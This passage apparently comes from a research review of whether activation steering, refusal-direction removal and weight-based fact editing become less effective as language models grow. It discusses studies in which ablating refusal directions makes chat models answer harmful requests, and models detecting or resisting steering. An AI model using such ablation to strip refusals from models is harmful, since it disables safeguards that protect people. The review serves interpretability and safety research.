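These results are hard to extend to large chat models. The Pythia models had no post-training, the largest one here is a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 70B, and every answer is a single token. Linear accessibility was also zero through roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers in the models Billa examined most closely, whereas CAA steered refusal in Llama 2 best at about 40% of the depth. If the measure is taken strictly, steering at that depth should fail.

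Billa's own test of refusal, in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests at each layer, instead of linear accessibility. This measure is much closer to an ordinary probe. It correlated strongly with the effect of steering across eight layers (a rank correlation of 0.945), although ordinary probes had predicted steering poorly for facts. How well a direction can be read may therefore predict how well it steers better for refusal than for factual answers, but the evidence is from one behaviour in a 1B model.

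## Whether refusal depends on one direction or several

Removing a refusal direction tests redundancy more directly than steering along it, because a model with other refusal directions should keep refusing. The first large study found that a single direction accounted for refusal in chat models of every size it covered. Later studies found several refusal directions in similar models. Whether a single direction matters less in larger models seems to depend on the model family.

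### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Setting the activations' component along the direction to zero largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

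They concluded that one direction mediates refusal in all 13 models and reported no trend with size, but warned that the result might not hold in larger models. The scores they used to choose the directions allow a rough check. Each score is the average log-odds that an answer opens with a refusal, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance, 2 means about 88% and −4 means about 2%.

| Family and sizes | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
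|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | −4.4, −5.4, −5.1, −4.2 | 1.6, 1.1, 1.6, 1.9 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | −6.7, −11.1 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | −14.4, −12.2 | 6.7, 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | −5.3, −4.4, −4.6 | 5.9, 2.8, 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | −9.7, −7.8 | 7.7, 0.1 |

Removing the direction worked at every size. In four families it worked slightly less well in the largest model than in the smallest, but in Yi it worked much better in the largest. The effect of adding the direction hardly changed across a 40-fold range of sizes in Qwen. It dropped sharply only in Llama 3, where the 70B model was about as likely to refuse as not after the direction was added. That drop is weak evidence that the larger model resists steering, because Arditi and colleagues picked the direction that worked best when removed and required only that adding it score above 0. The scores are also based on only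 32 requests of each kind and the first token of each answer.

A second test does show a decline in one family, Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 159 harmful requests it then answered. With the standard system prompts, Llama 2 answered 23% at 7B, 7% at 13B and 4% at 70B, while Qwen stayed between 78% and 84% from 7B to 72B. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 answered 80%, 61% and 63%. This fall from 7B to 13B, with no further decline at 70B, resembles the results for refusal steering in the same models. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety instructions, which may give the model a second route to refusal, but further tests suggested that the prompt's content does not fully explain the difference between the families.

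### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. Adding more of a refusal direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from N directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and contains every combination

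r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. In a refusal cone, every such combination should affect refusal.

If b₁ points east on a map and b₂ points north, the two-dimensional cone is the quarter of the map between them. It includes north-east, which puts equal weight on both directions, but not south-east, which needs a negative weight on north that would work against refusal. If only the eastward direction controlled refusal, a push to the north would do nothing and the cone would fail at its northern edge. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that cones tend to fail first at their edges.

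They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But a cone alone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model's refusal depends only on the north-east direction. East and north each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so a push along either also moves the activation north-east. If that is enough to change whether the model refuses, the search will find a two-dimensional cone even though the model has only one refusal direction.

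### Why orthogonal directions can interact

Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change its component along an orthogonal direction at that layer, but it can change that component in later layers, which may compute it partly from the removed one. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the next layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, which gives (3, 7). If a researcher removes the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 7.

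In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer considered.

They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more reduced it more than removing the difference-of-means direction did. By contrast, removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers reduced refusal no more than removing one.

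This is better evidence than the cones that several directions contribute separately to refusal. It comes from a model with only 2 billion parameters, so having several refusal directions is not unique to large models. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Cones in Qwen 2.5 from 1.5B to 14B

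Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether model size matters by building cones of increasing dimension in four Qwen 2.5 models and removing directions sampled from each cone, one at a time. In every model, the weakest directions had less effect as the cone gained dimensions. Their effect declined faster in the smaller models, so the larger ones appeared to support cones with more dimensions.

The suggested explanation is that the 14B model's wider residual stream, with 5,120 dimensions compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model, leaves more room for distinct directions. But even 1,536 dimensions have room for far more than five orthogonal directions, so a simple shortage of space can't be what limits the small model.

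Width could also help because random directions overlap less in a wider stream, so removing a refusal direction may disturb other information less. A search in a wider stream also has more numbers to adjust, with 7,680 in a five-dimensional cone at 1.5B and 25,600 at 14B. The researchers fitted both cones to the same 1,184 harmful requests, so the larger search is more likely to find vectors that change the answer even if the model makes little use of them. Neither effect would mean that the larger model has extra directions as backups.

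The single-direction results suggest that the larger model in this family does not have more backup directions for refusal. Removing the best single direction produced harmful answers to about half of the test requests at 1.5B and about three quarters at 14B, whereas more backups should have made removal less effective at 14B. Part of the rise may come from the larger model's greater ability, because the test scores the content of the answers and a small model may stop refusing without giving a useful answer. This could also lower the scores for the small model's cones.

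Training data offers another explanation for how many dimensions refusal occupies. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B and traced its concentrated refusal representation partly to refusals that begin with the same words. The study measures concentration with the stable rank, a count of effective dimensions. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it is

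stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 4 if four starting tokens are equally common. In controlled fine-tuning at a fixed model size, more varied openings were associated with refusal representations spread over more dimensions. So if two Qwen models were trained on refusals that differed in variety, their cones could differ for reasons unrelated to width. Labunets tested only one small model, and nobody has checked this explanation in Qwen.

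### A different pattern in Qwen3

In the newer Qwen3 family, a single direction seems to matter less in larger models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, compared models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A single direction accounted for most refusals in the smallest model but for few at 8B and 14B, whether it was found with a Recursive Feature Machine or the difference of means. Removing several directions had a much larger effect than removing one at 8B, but the 14B model kept most of its refusals even with several removed.

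These results match the redundancy prediction, but they have other possible explanations. The smallest model's refusals were fragile, and removing random directions weakened them too, which did not happen at 8B or 14B. At 14B, the method may have missed the directions that matter. Removing directions also lowered that model's MMLU score, which Winninger could not explain. Two language models judged the answers, and Winninger warns that changing a judge's instructions can change the scores it gives.

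Size also cannot be the whole explanation. Winninger found that one direction accounted for most refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B but not in Qwen3 8B, which is almost the same size. These two models differ more in this respect than the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models in the study by Wollschläger and colleagues. Unlike Qwen 2.5 models, Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer. This may give them another chance to recognise a harmful request, although Winninger did not test this.

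### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, sometimes because they lack the ability, as when a user asks a text model to draw a picture, and sometimes because the request is too vague to answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

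In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines well below 1, typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were close (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost at right angles (−0.06). When the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the average cosine between the versions was at least 0.95, so the differences were not just noise from small samples.

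Steering along any of the directions nevertheless had a similar effect on how often Gemma refused. At the strength used for the main comparison, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. These rates are similar partly because they cannot exceed 100%. At 60% of that strength, the seven directions related to safety made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of harmless requests, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had a clearly weaker effect than the others even at the main strength.

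The directions more clearly affected the reasons Gemma gave. When it was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 sampled answers stated that an AI could not do such things. Its answers always cited safety or ethics when it was steered along the direction for professional advice.

Different directions could produce similar amounts of refusal because they share a component. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.71 with a common refusal direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.71², or about 0.5, which is typical of the values in Gemma. Steering along either one would then push along the common direction with 71% of the steering strength. In support of this, Joad and colleagues found that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds affected refusals much more broadly than most of the separate directions did.

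Removing one direction derived from harmful requests left other components of refusal in place. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the requests it had previously refused in each safety-related category, but 34% to 45% in the four other categories. This shows that different refusals have different causes, but it doesn't show that any one refusal has a backup. A model could use one direction to decline harmful requests and another to decline vague ones, without either being able to replace the other. To show redundancy, researchers would have to find a request that the model still refuses when either direction is removed alone but answers when both are removed.

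Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be spread across more directions than other refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more components for mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. But variation in activations does not show which components affect the answer. The study by Joad and colleagues also does not show an effect of size, because its three models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

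### Why adding one direction can work when removing it does not

Wollschläger and colleagues found that inducing refusal in Qwen 2.5 models was easier than removing it. Almost every direction they sampled, even from cones with many dimensions, could make the models refuse harmless requests, but removing the weakest ones did little to reduce refusal.

Redundancy would produce this difference. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals add up to more than 2. A harmful request sets both signals to 3, and a harmless one sets both to 0. Adding 3 to either signal makes the model refuse the harmless request. But removing one signal from the harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses unless the other is removed too. An experiment that only adds directions therefore cannot show how many a model uses.

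The same difference can arise without any redundancy. A researcher can lengthen an added vector until it works, but can only reduce a component to zero once. (Subtracting a vector, as in the Llama 2 experiments, is also a push of adjustable length.)

Geometry also makes removing a direction weaker than adding it. Suppose a model has one true refusal direction, and a five-dimensional cone is arranged evenly around it. Each basis direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the true one. Adding a basis direction pushes along the true direction with 45% of full strength, but removing it takes away only 0.45², or 20%, of an activation that lies along the true direction. Both percentages shrink as the cone gains dimensions, and the one for removal shrinks faster.

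Results from Qwen3 8B complicate this account, because several of its directions behaved in the opposite way. Winninger found that the first direction could induce refusal, but the second soon turned the text into nonsense and the next three had little or no effect. Yet removing some of these later directions along with the first greatly reduced refusal. The contrast with Qwen 2.5 probably comes partly from the search methods, since Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction to induce refusal, while Winninger looked for directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The later directions might also work only in combination, or only when the request is actually harmful. Winninger leaves open whether the cause is an implementation error or a misunderstanding of the geometry.

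## Recovery from steering in Llama 3.3 70B and a false-fact test in Gemma 3

Resistance to steering can also appear in the text a model writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, while the four smaller models almost never did. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family became incoherent before they gave a false answer. Both results suggest that steering gets harder with size, but neither isolates size as the cause.

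### How the recovery test worked

McKenzie and colleagues asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest. While a model wrote its answer, they added the direction of one unrelated SAE feature to the residual stream at every token. They chose features at random after excluding those most active in the model's unsteered answers to the same question. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract features, because a drift towards Hawaiian tourism is easier to spot than a drift towards politeness.

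A steering strength that derails a model with one feature may do almost nothing with another, so they calibrated each feature separately to find the strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Scores varied too much for a simple binary search, which halves the range of possible strengths at each step, so they used a version that updates the probability of each strength being the right one. Most answers either stayed on topic or went completely wrong, so an average of 30.5, for example, could come from 30% of answers scoring 90 and 70% scoring 5.

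Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started again, with words such as "Wait, that's not right". An answer showed endogenous steering resistance (ESR) if it had at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first.

In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model told the user to stand with both feet together and count how often they felt a "zap". It then apologised and explained how to count possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

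### How often the models recovered

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, each restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 answers. Four other judge models also ranked the 70B model highest. Steering the 70B model with directions taken from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE features gave a similar ESR rate of 3.6%.

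Recovery this rare has little effect on steerability. If every successful restart added 75 points, as in the probability example, the average score would rise by 0.038 × 75, or about 3 points, from 26 to 29. McKenzie and colleagues say their result is consistent with the weaker refusal steering that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2 70B. But Ali and colleagues measured the model's preference between two fixed answers, so the model could not restart.

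The rate also depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues told the models to stop and get back on track if they drifted off topic, restarts in the 70B model rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and ESR rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They report that the effect grew with model size, which is true in percentage points. But ESR in Llama 3.1 8B rose more than fivefold, from 0.4% to 2.2%, compared with about fourfold in the 70B model.

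Training can matter more than size. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that went off topic, included an acknowledgment of this and then started again. Its ESR rate rose to 18.3%, almost five times the 70B model's rate without the extra prompt. The model learned to restart more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not increase. Llama 3.3 70B could have learned a weaker form of this behavior during its own training.

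### Noticing an error and staying on topic

A restart could be a response to the off-topic text the model has already written, so it does not require the model to detect the added vector. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers that the 70B model had written under steering, and had the same model continue them as its own answers with steering turned off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

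Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. McKenzie and colleagues report this control only for the 70B model. Giving the smaller models the same openings would show whether they fail to correct off-topic text even without steering. If they do, the difference between sizes would reflect how well the models spot mistakes in text rather than how well they resist steering.

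A second control examined what happens after a restart. Once a model has written a few sentences on the right topic, those sentences may be enough to keep the rest on topic. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text for 447 episodes of successful recovery, all written under steering:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
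| The model's own text after it restarted | 54.5 |

The supplied opening, which was as long as the text that followed the restart, accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that the correction triggers, or both.

But how the episodes were chosen may explain some or all of the remaining half. An episode counts as ESR only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the third row leaves out failed restarts. The second row has no such filter. About half of all restarts fail. If the failed ones scored 8.7, the average over all restarts would be (54.5 + 8.7)/2, or 31.6, which is close to 30.4. A fair comparison would include every restart.

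Removing SAE features gives better evidence for an internal contribution. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity gave a rate of 7.9%. The 26 features seem to contribute, but the model still restarted about three quarters as often without them. On 20 new questions, removing them reduced successful recoveries from 12 to 9 in about 240 answers, a change too small to rule out chance.

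### Why the recovery test does not isolate size

McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They tested only one model above 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and it is a later release than the 8B model, which is Llama 3.1. Testing Llama 3.1 70B would at least show whether recovery from steering appeared with size or with the newer release.

They also steered the large model earlier, which left far more layers after the push:

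| Model | Steered layer | Depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41% | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 48% | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59% | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 62% | 10 |

They chose layer 33 for the 70B model after seeing that it produced clearer recoveries, and suggest that steering earlier gives later layers more chance to correct the effect. The directions they added there came from an SAE trained on layer 50. For Gemma 2 27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more recovery. Steering all five models at 40% of their depth would remove the difference in relative depth, although a larger model would still have more layers after the steered one.

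The judge also missed silent recovery, in which an answer drifts back to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that rated gradual changes, but dropped it when a human rater disagreed with it. The human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge rated 8 or more.

The calibration could hide silent recovery too. An answer that returns to the question without a restart counts as a single attempt, so it raises the first-attempt score. The search then increases the steering strength until the average falls to about 30. A model that often recovered silently would therefore need stronger steering but end up with about the same score as other models. Reporting the calibrated strengths as a share of each model's residual stream length would show this difference, and would probably be more informative about the effect of size than counting spoken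 corrections.

### The usable window in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small experiment that the poster had Claude carry out. Claude asked models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and tried to steer them to say "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in two versions of a sentence about the caracara.

For each Gemma 3 model, the post plots the share of answers that contain the word "owl" and the loss on five simple Python questions as steering strength increases. Together they show the usable steering window, which runs from L, the lowest strength that produces the intended behaviour often enough, to U, the highest strength that leaves other abilities acceptably intact. If L is higher than U, the method has no usable strength in that model.

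Suppose a small model starts to give the false answer at a strength of 2 and breaks down at 6, while a medium-sized model starts at 20 and breaks down at 30. The medium-sized model's window is wider in raw units, but the ratio U/L has fallen from 3 to 1.5, so there is less room for error. If a large model starts to give the false answer only at 50 but breaks down at 40, its window has closed. Both limits use the same vector in the same model, so a longer vector cannot open or close the window by itself. The window is therefore a better basis for comparing model sizes than behaviour at one fixed strength.

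For the caracara question, the smaller Gemma models had a range of steering strengths at which they output "owl" and stayed coherent, but the larger ones became incoherent before they output "owl". The post also reports tests of two more questions on the three smallest models, with steering towards Sydney instead of Canberra and Venus instead of Mercury. The range of usable strengths again shrank as the models got larger.

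### Objections to the false-fact test

Commenters on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* objected that it used the simplest kind of steering, and suggested trying more layers, more varied questions and better vectors. One commenter, who was developing a method based on the model's weights, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 from 270M to 12B parameters. The poster agreed that the test was meant to raise an alarm, not settle the matter, but the difference between model sizes still worried them.

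The damage score is also coarse, since each of the five coding questions is worth 20 percentage points. The caracara vector came from "owl" and "hawk" rather than the right answer, "falcon", so it may have done little to weaken that answer.

A well-known fact may also be unusually hard to change by steering. The poster thought false facts were probably harder to induce than other behaviours, and that a model might be easier to steer on something it only infers, such as whether it is being tested. If larger models start out surer of "falcon", that alone could create a trend with size, but the poster did not report how sure each model was.

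Other results in Gemma 3 are evidence against a general resistance to steering. When Zekun Wu's group steered which tool the models chose, the larger ones generally responded more. One commenter wondered whether Google had done something to its open models that blocks simple steering, and this result makes that less likely too.

A larger test of false answers found little effect of size in another family. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) steered models towards a chosen wrong answer on 150 factual questions, using a separate vector for each question. Averaged over six strengths, Qwen 2.5 7B gave that answer in 24.2% of trials and Qwen 2.5 32B in 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models of similar size from different families differed more, with 14.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 33.0% in Llama 3 8B. However, averaging over strengths can hide a narrowing of the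 range of strengths that work, and at the highest strength 55% of the 32B model's answers were incoherent.

### Deliberate correction

If larger models resist steering because they detect and correct it, models that are better at detecting it should be harder to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by fine-tuning models to report when someone had added a vector and which concept it stood for. After training, the larger models detected more of the added vectors. Llama 3 70B detected 87% and the 8B model 43%, while Qwen 2.5 32B detected 96% and the 7B model 86%.

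But detecting steering did not help the models resist it. All five models tested on the factual questions became easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, while the trained ones wrote fluent text that more often gave the intended wrong answer. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' factual recall, so the comparison doesn't rule out a small benefit from detection.

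It is also unclear how well models detect steering without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that the most capable Claude models tested were generally the best at detecting added concepts, but the trends were complex and depended on post-training. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a 32B Qwen model even though its answers denied any, and these signs weakened in the final layers. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to their input. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and called the results "fairly messy".

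Self-correction in the written answer is an especially poor explanation for the Gemma 3 result, because the test counted any answer containing "owl" as successfully steered. This would include an answer in which the model wrote "owl", apologised and changed it to "falcon".

### Factual recall spread over more layers

The poster of *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suspected that larger models recall facts through stronger circuits spread over more layers, so steering at one layer leaves enough of the circuit intact to produce the right answer. This is a version of the redundancy prediction. Another commenter suggested self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when one part stops working.

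Neither suggestion is supported by a measurement, and both leave something unexplained. Redundancy would explain a high lower limit, because more of the model would keep producing "falcon", but it would not explain why the model breaks down at a given strength. The window could close because L rises, U falls or both change, and the post's conclusion is compatible with all three.

### Steering along curved paths

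The remaining explanation is that a straight push moves a larger model's activations outside their normal range, and later layers then handle them badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this idea in its model of steering, where a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks as the push gets stronger and reduces the language model's abilities. Because the paper assumes this decline, evidence for it has to come from experiments that keep activations in their normal range.

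Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie roughly on a circle, in the order of the week. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no day lies. If the radius is 1 and the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for a line between neighbouring days.

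Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activation along it instead of in a straight line. The most likely answer then passed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. With straight steering, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and some points on the line favoured words that were not days.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural these outputs were by comparing them with the model's unsteered answers. For two sets of probabilities p and q, the distance is

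−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 if they are identical. If p puts everything on Tuesday and q is split equally between Tuesday and Wednesday, the sum is √0.5, or 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35. Added up along the path, the distance from the nearest natural output was 0.34 for curved steering between weekdays and 0.93 for straight steering. Over four tasks, the curved paths were about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs.

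This is good evidence that leaving the normal range distorts a model's output. But both paths in the experiment start and end at the same points, so a straight push of the right length still reaches Thursday. The curved path helps mostly at the points in between. Ordinary steering has no fixed end point and can fall short or overshoot.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a different curved method on behaviours, with mixed results. On multiple-choice questions, the curved method increased power-seeking answers in Llama 3.2 1B by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. When the same model wrote free text, straight steering raised its rudeness rating by 86 points on a 100-point scale, compared with only 26 for the curved method. The paper tested no models above 4B parameters.

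None of these experiments shows that activations curve more in larger models, as this explanation assumes. Raval and colleagues measure curvature by dividing the distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 means the surface is flat between them, and larger ratios mean more curvature. Researchers could calculate this ratio at every size of Gemma 3 without steering the models.

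Damage may not be the only reason a window closes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Increasing a vector's strength can therefore change the kind of effect it has as well as the size. In a large model, the "owl" vector might stop meaning "owl" before it leaves the normal range.

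### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful test would run several sizes of Gemma 3 on a few hundred questions, chosen so that every model is about equally sure of the right answer before steering. For each question, researchers would build a vector from the right answer to a wrong one. They would then compare three kinds of push: a straight one at a single layer, straight ones at several layers, and one at a single layer that keeps activations in their normal range. The explanations predict different results in the larger models:

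| Observation | Deliberate correction | Recall spread over layers | Activations outside normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer, straight push at one layer | False, corrected later | Correct | Incoherent |
| Straight pushes at several layers | False, corrected later | False | Incoherent |
| Push kept in the normal range, one layer | False, corrected later | Correct | False and coherent |

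The first column covers only corrections that appear in the text. A model that corrected itself before writing anything would look much like one with spread-out recall. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow the push from layer to layer. Pushes at several layers also need care, because splitting a push makes each part smaller and may keep it closer to the normal range.

The third kind of push is the hardest to build because falcons and owls, unlike days of the week, have no natural order to fit a curve through. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a method that needs no such order. It trains a separate diffusion model on ordinary activations and uses it to move a steered activation back towards the normal range while trying to preserve its meaning. If the larger Gemma models then said "owl" and could still write working Python, the straight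 push would have been the problem. If they went back to "falcon", the diffusion model might have removed the push, so researchers would first have to check that the same procedure preserves "owl" in a small model.

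## Editing single facts in models from 345 million to 20 billion parameters

Researchers can also make a model give a false answer by rewriting its weights. In tests on models from 345 million to 6 billion parameters, the best-known editing method succeeded on almost every fact, so size could make little difference to its success rate. Size could matter more for related facts that should change along with the edited one. Larger models did better on these in a 2023 study, but most of the models came from different families, so size may not explain the difference. No newer experiment isolates the effect of size at 30 billion parameters or more.

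### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. An MLP has two main matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream at a token into a longer vector, and the second turns that vector into the MLP's output.

ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The longer vector is a key, k, that identifies a subject such as the Space Needle. The output, Wk, is a value that carries facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

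1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle", and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. The average is k*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's own output at that token. A penalty keeps v* from changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
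3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* and alters the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here Ŵ is the new matrix and Λ points from the old value to the new one. The columns of K are the keys already stored, and C = KKᵀ describes which directions are most common among them. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia text.

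The formula comes from minimising the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖², where V holds the stored values, under the condition that Ŵk* = v*. Setting the derivative to zero gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, and the condition then determines Λ. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have two dimensions. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (0, 1). The value (1, 0) means Paris and (0, 1) means Rome. A matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) maps both landmarks' keys to Paris.

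To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we set k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). If C is the identity matrix, Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it maps the Eiffel Tower to (0, 1), or Rome, and still maps the Louvre to (1, 0), or Paris.

The Louvre keeps its value because its key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's. But the value of a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would move from (1.4, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), partly towards Rome.

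C can prevent this. If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so the third landmark keeps its value exactly. (The same weights let a probe read "cat" without interference from "happy" in the earlier example.) But the Louvre's key is no longer in the sample, and its value would now change to (1.75, −0.75). The 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions of a real layer, so ROME can keep the total change to their values small but cannot keep every value the same.

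Key vectors have more dimensions in larger models, so they may overlap less, as concept directions may in a wider residual stream. Editing one fact may then disturb other facts less.

### Direct success at four model sizes

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts. Each fact comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still right. They edited three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and the 6B GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI. All rows are percentages except the third, which is in percentage points:

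| Measure | GPT-2 345M | GPT-2 774M | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt: new answer more likely than old | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Rephrased prompts: new answer more likely than old | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 99.1 |
| Rephrased prompts: average lead of new answer | 56.9 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Neighbours: old answer more likely than new | about 72 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 78.9 |
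| Neighbours before the edit | 74.9 | 75.7 | 78.1 | 83.0 |

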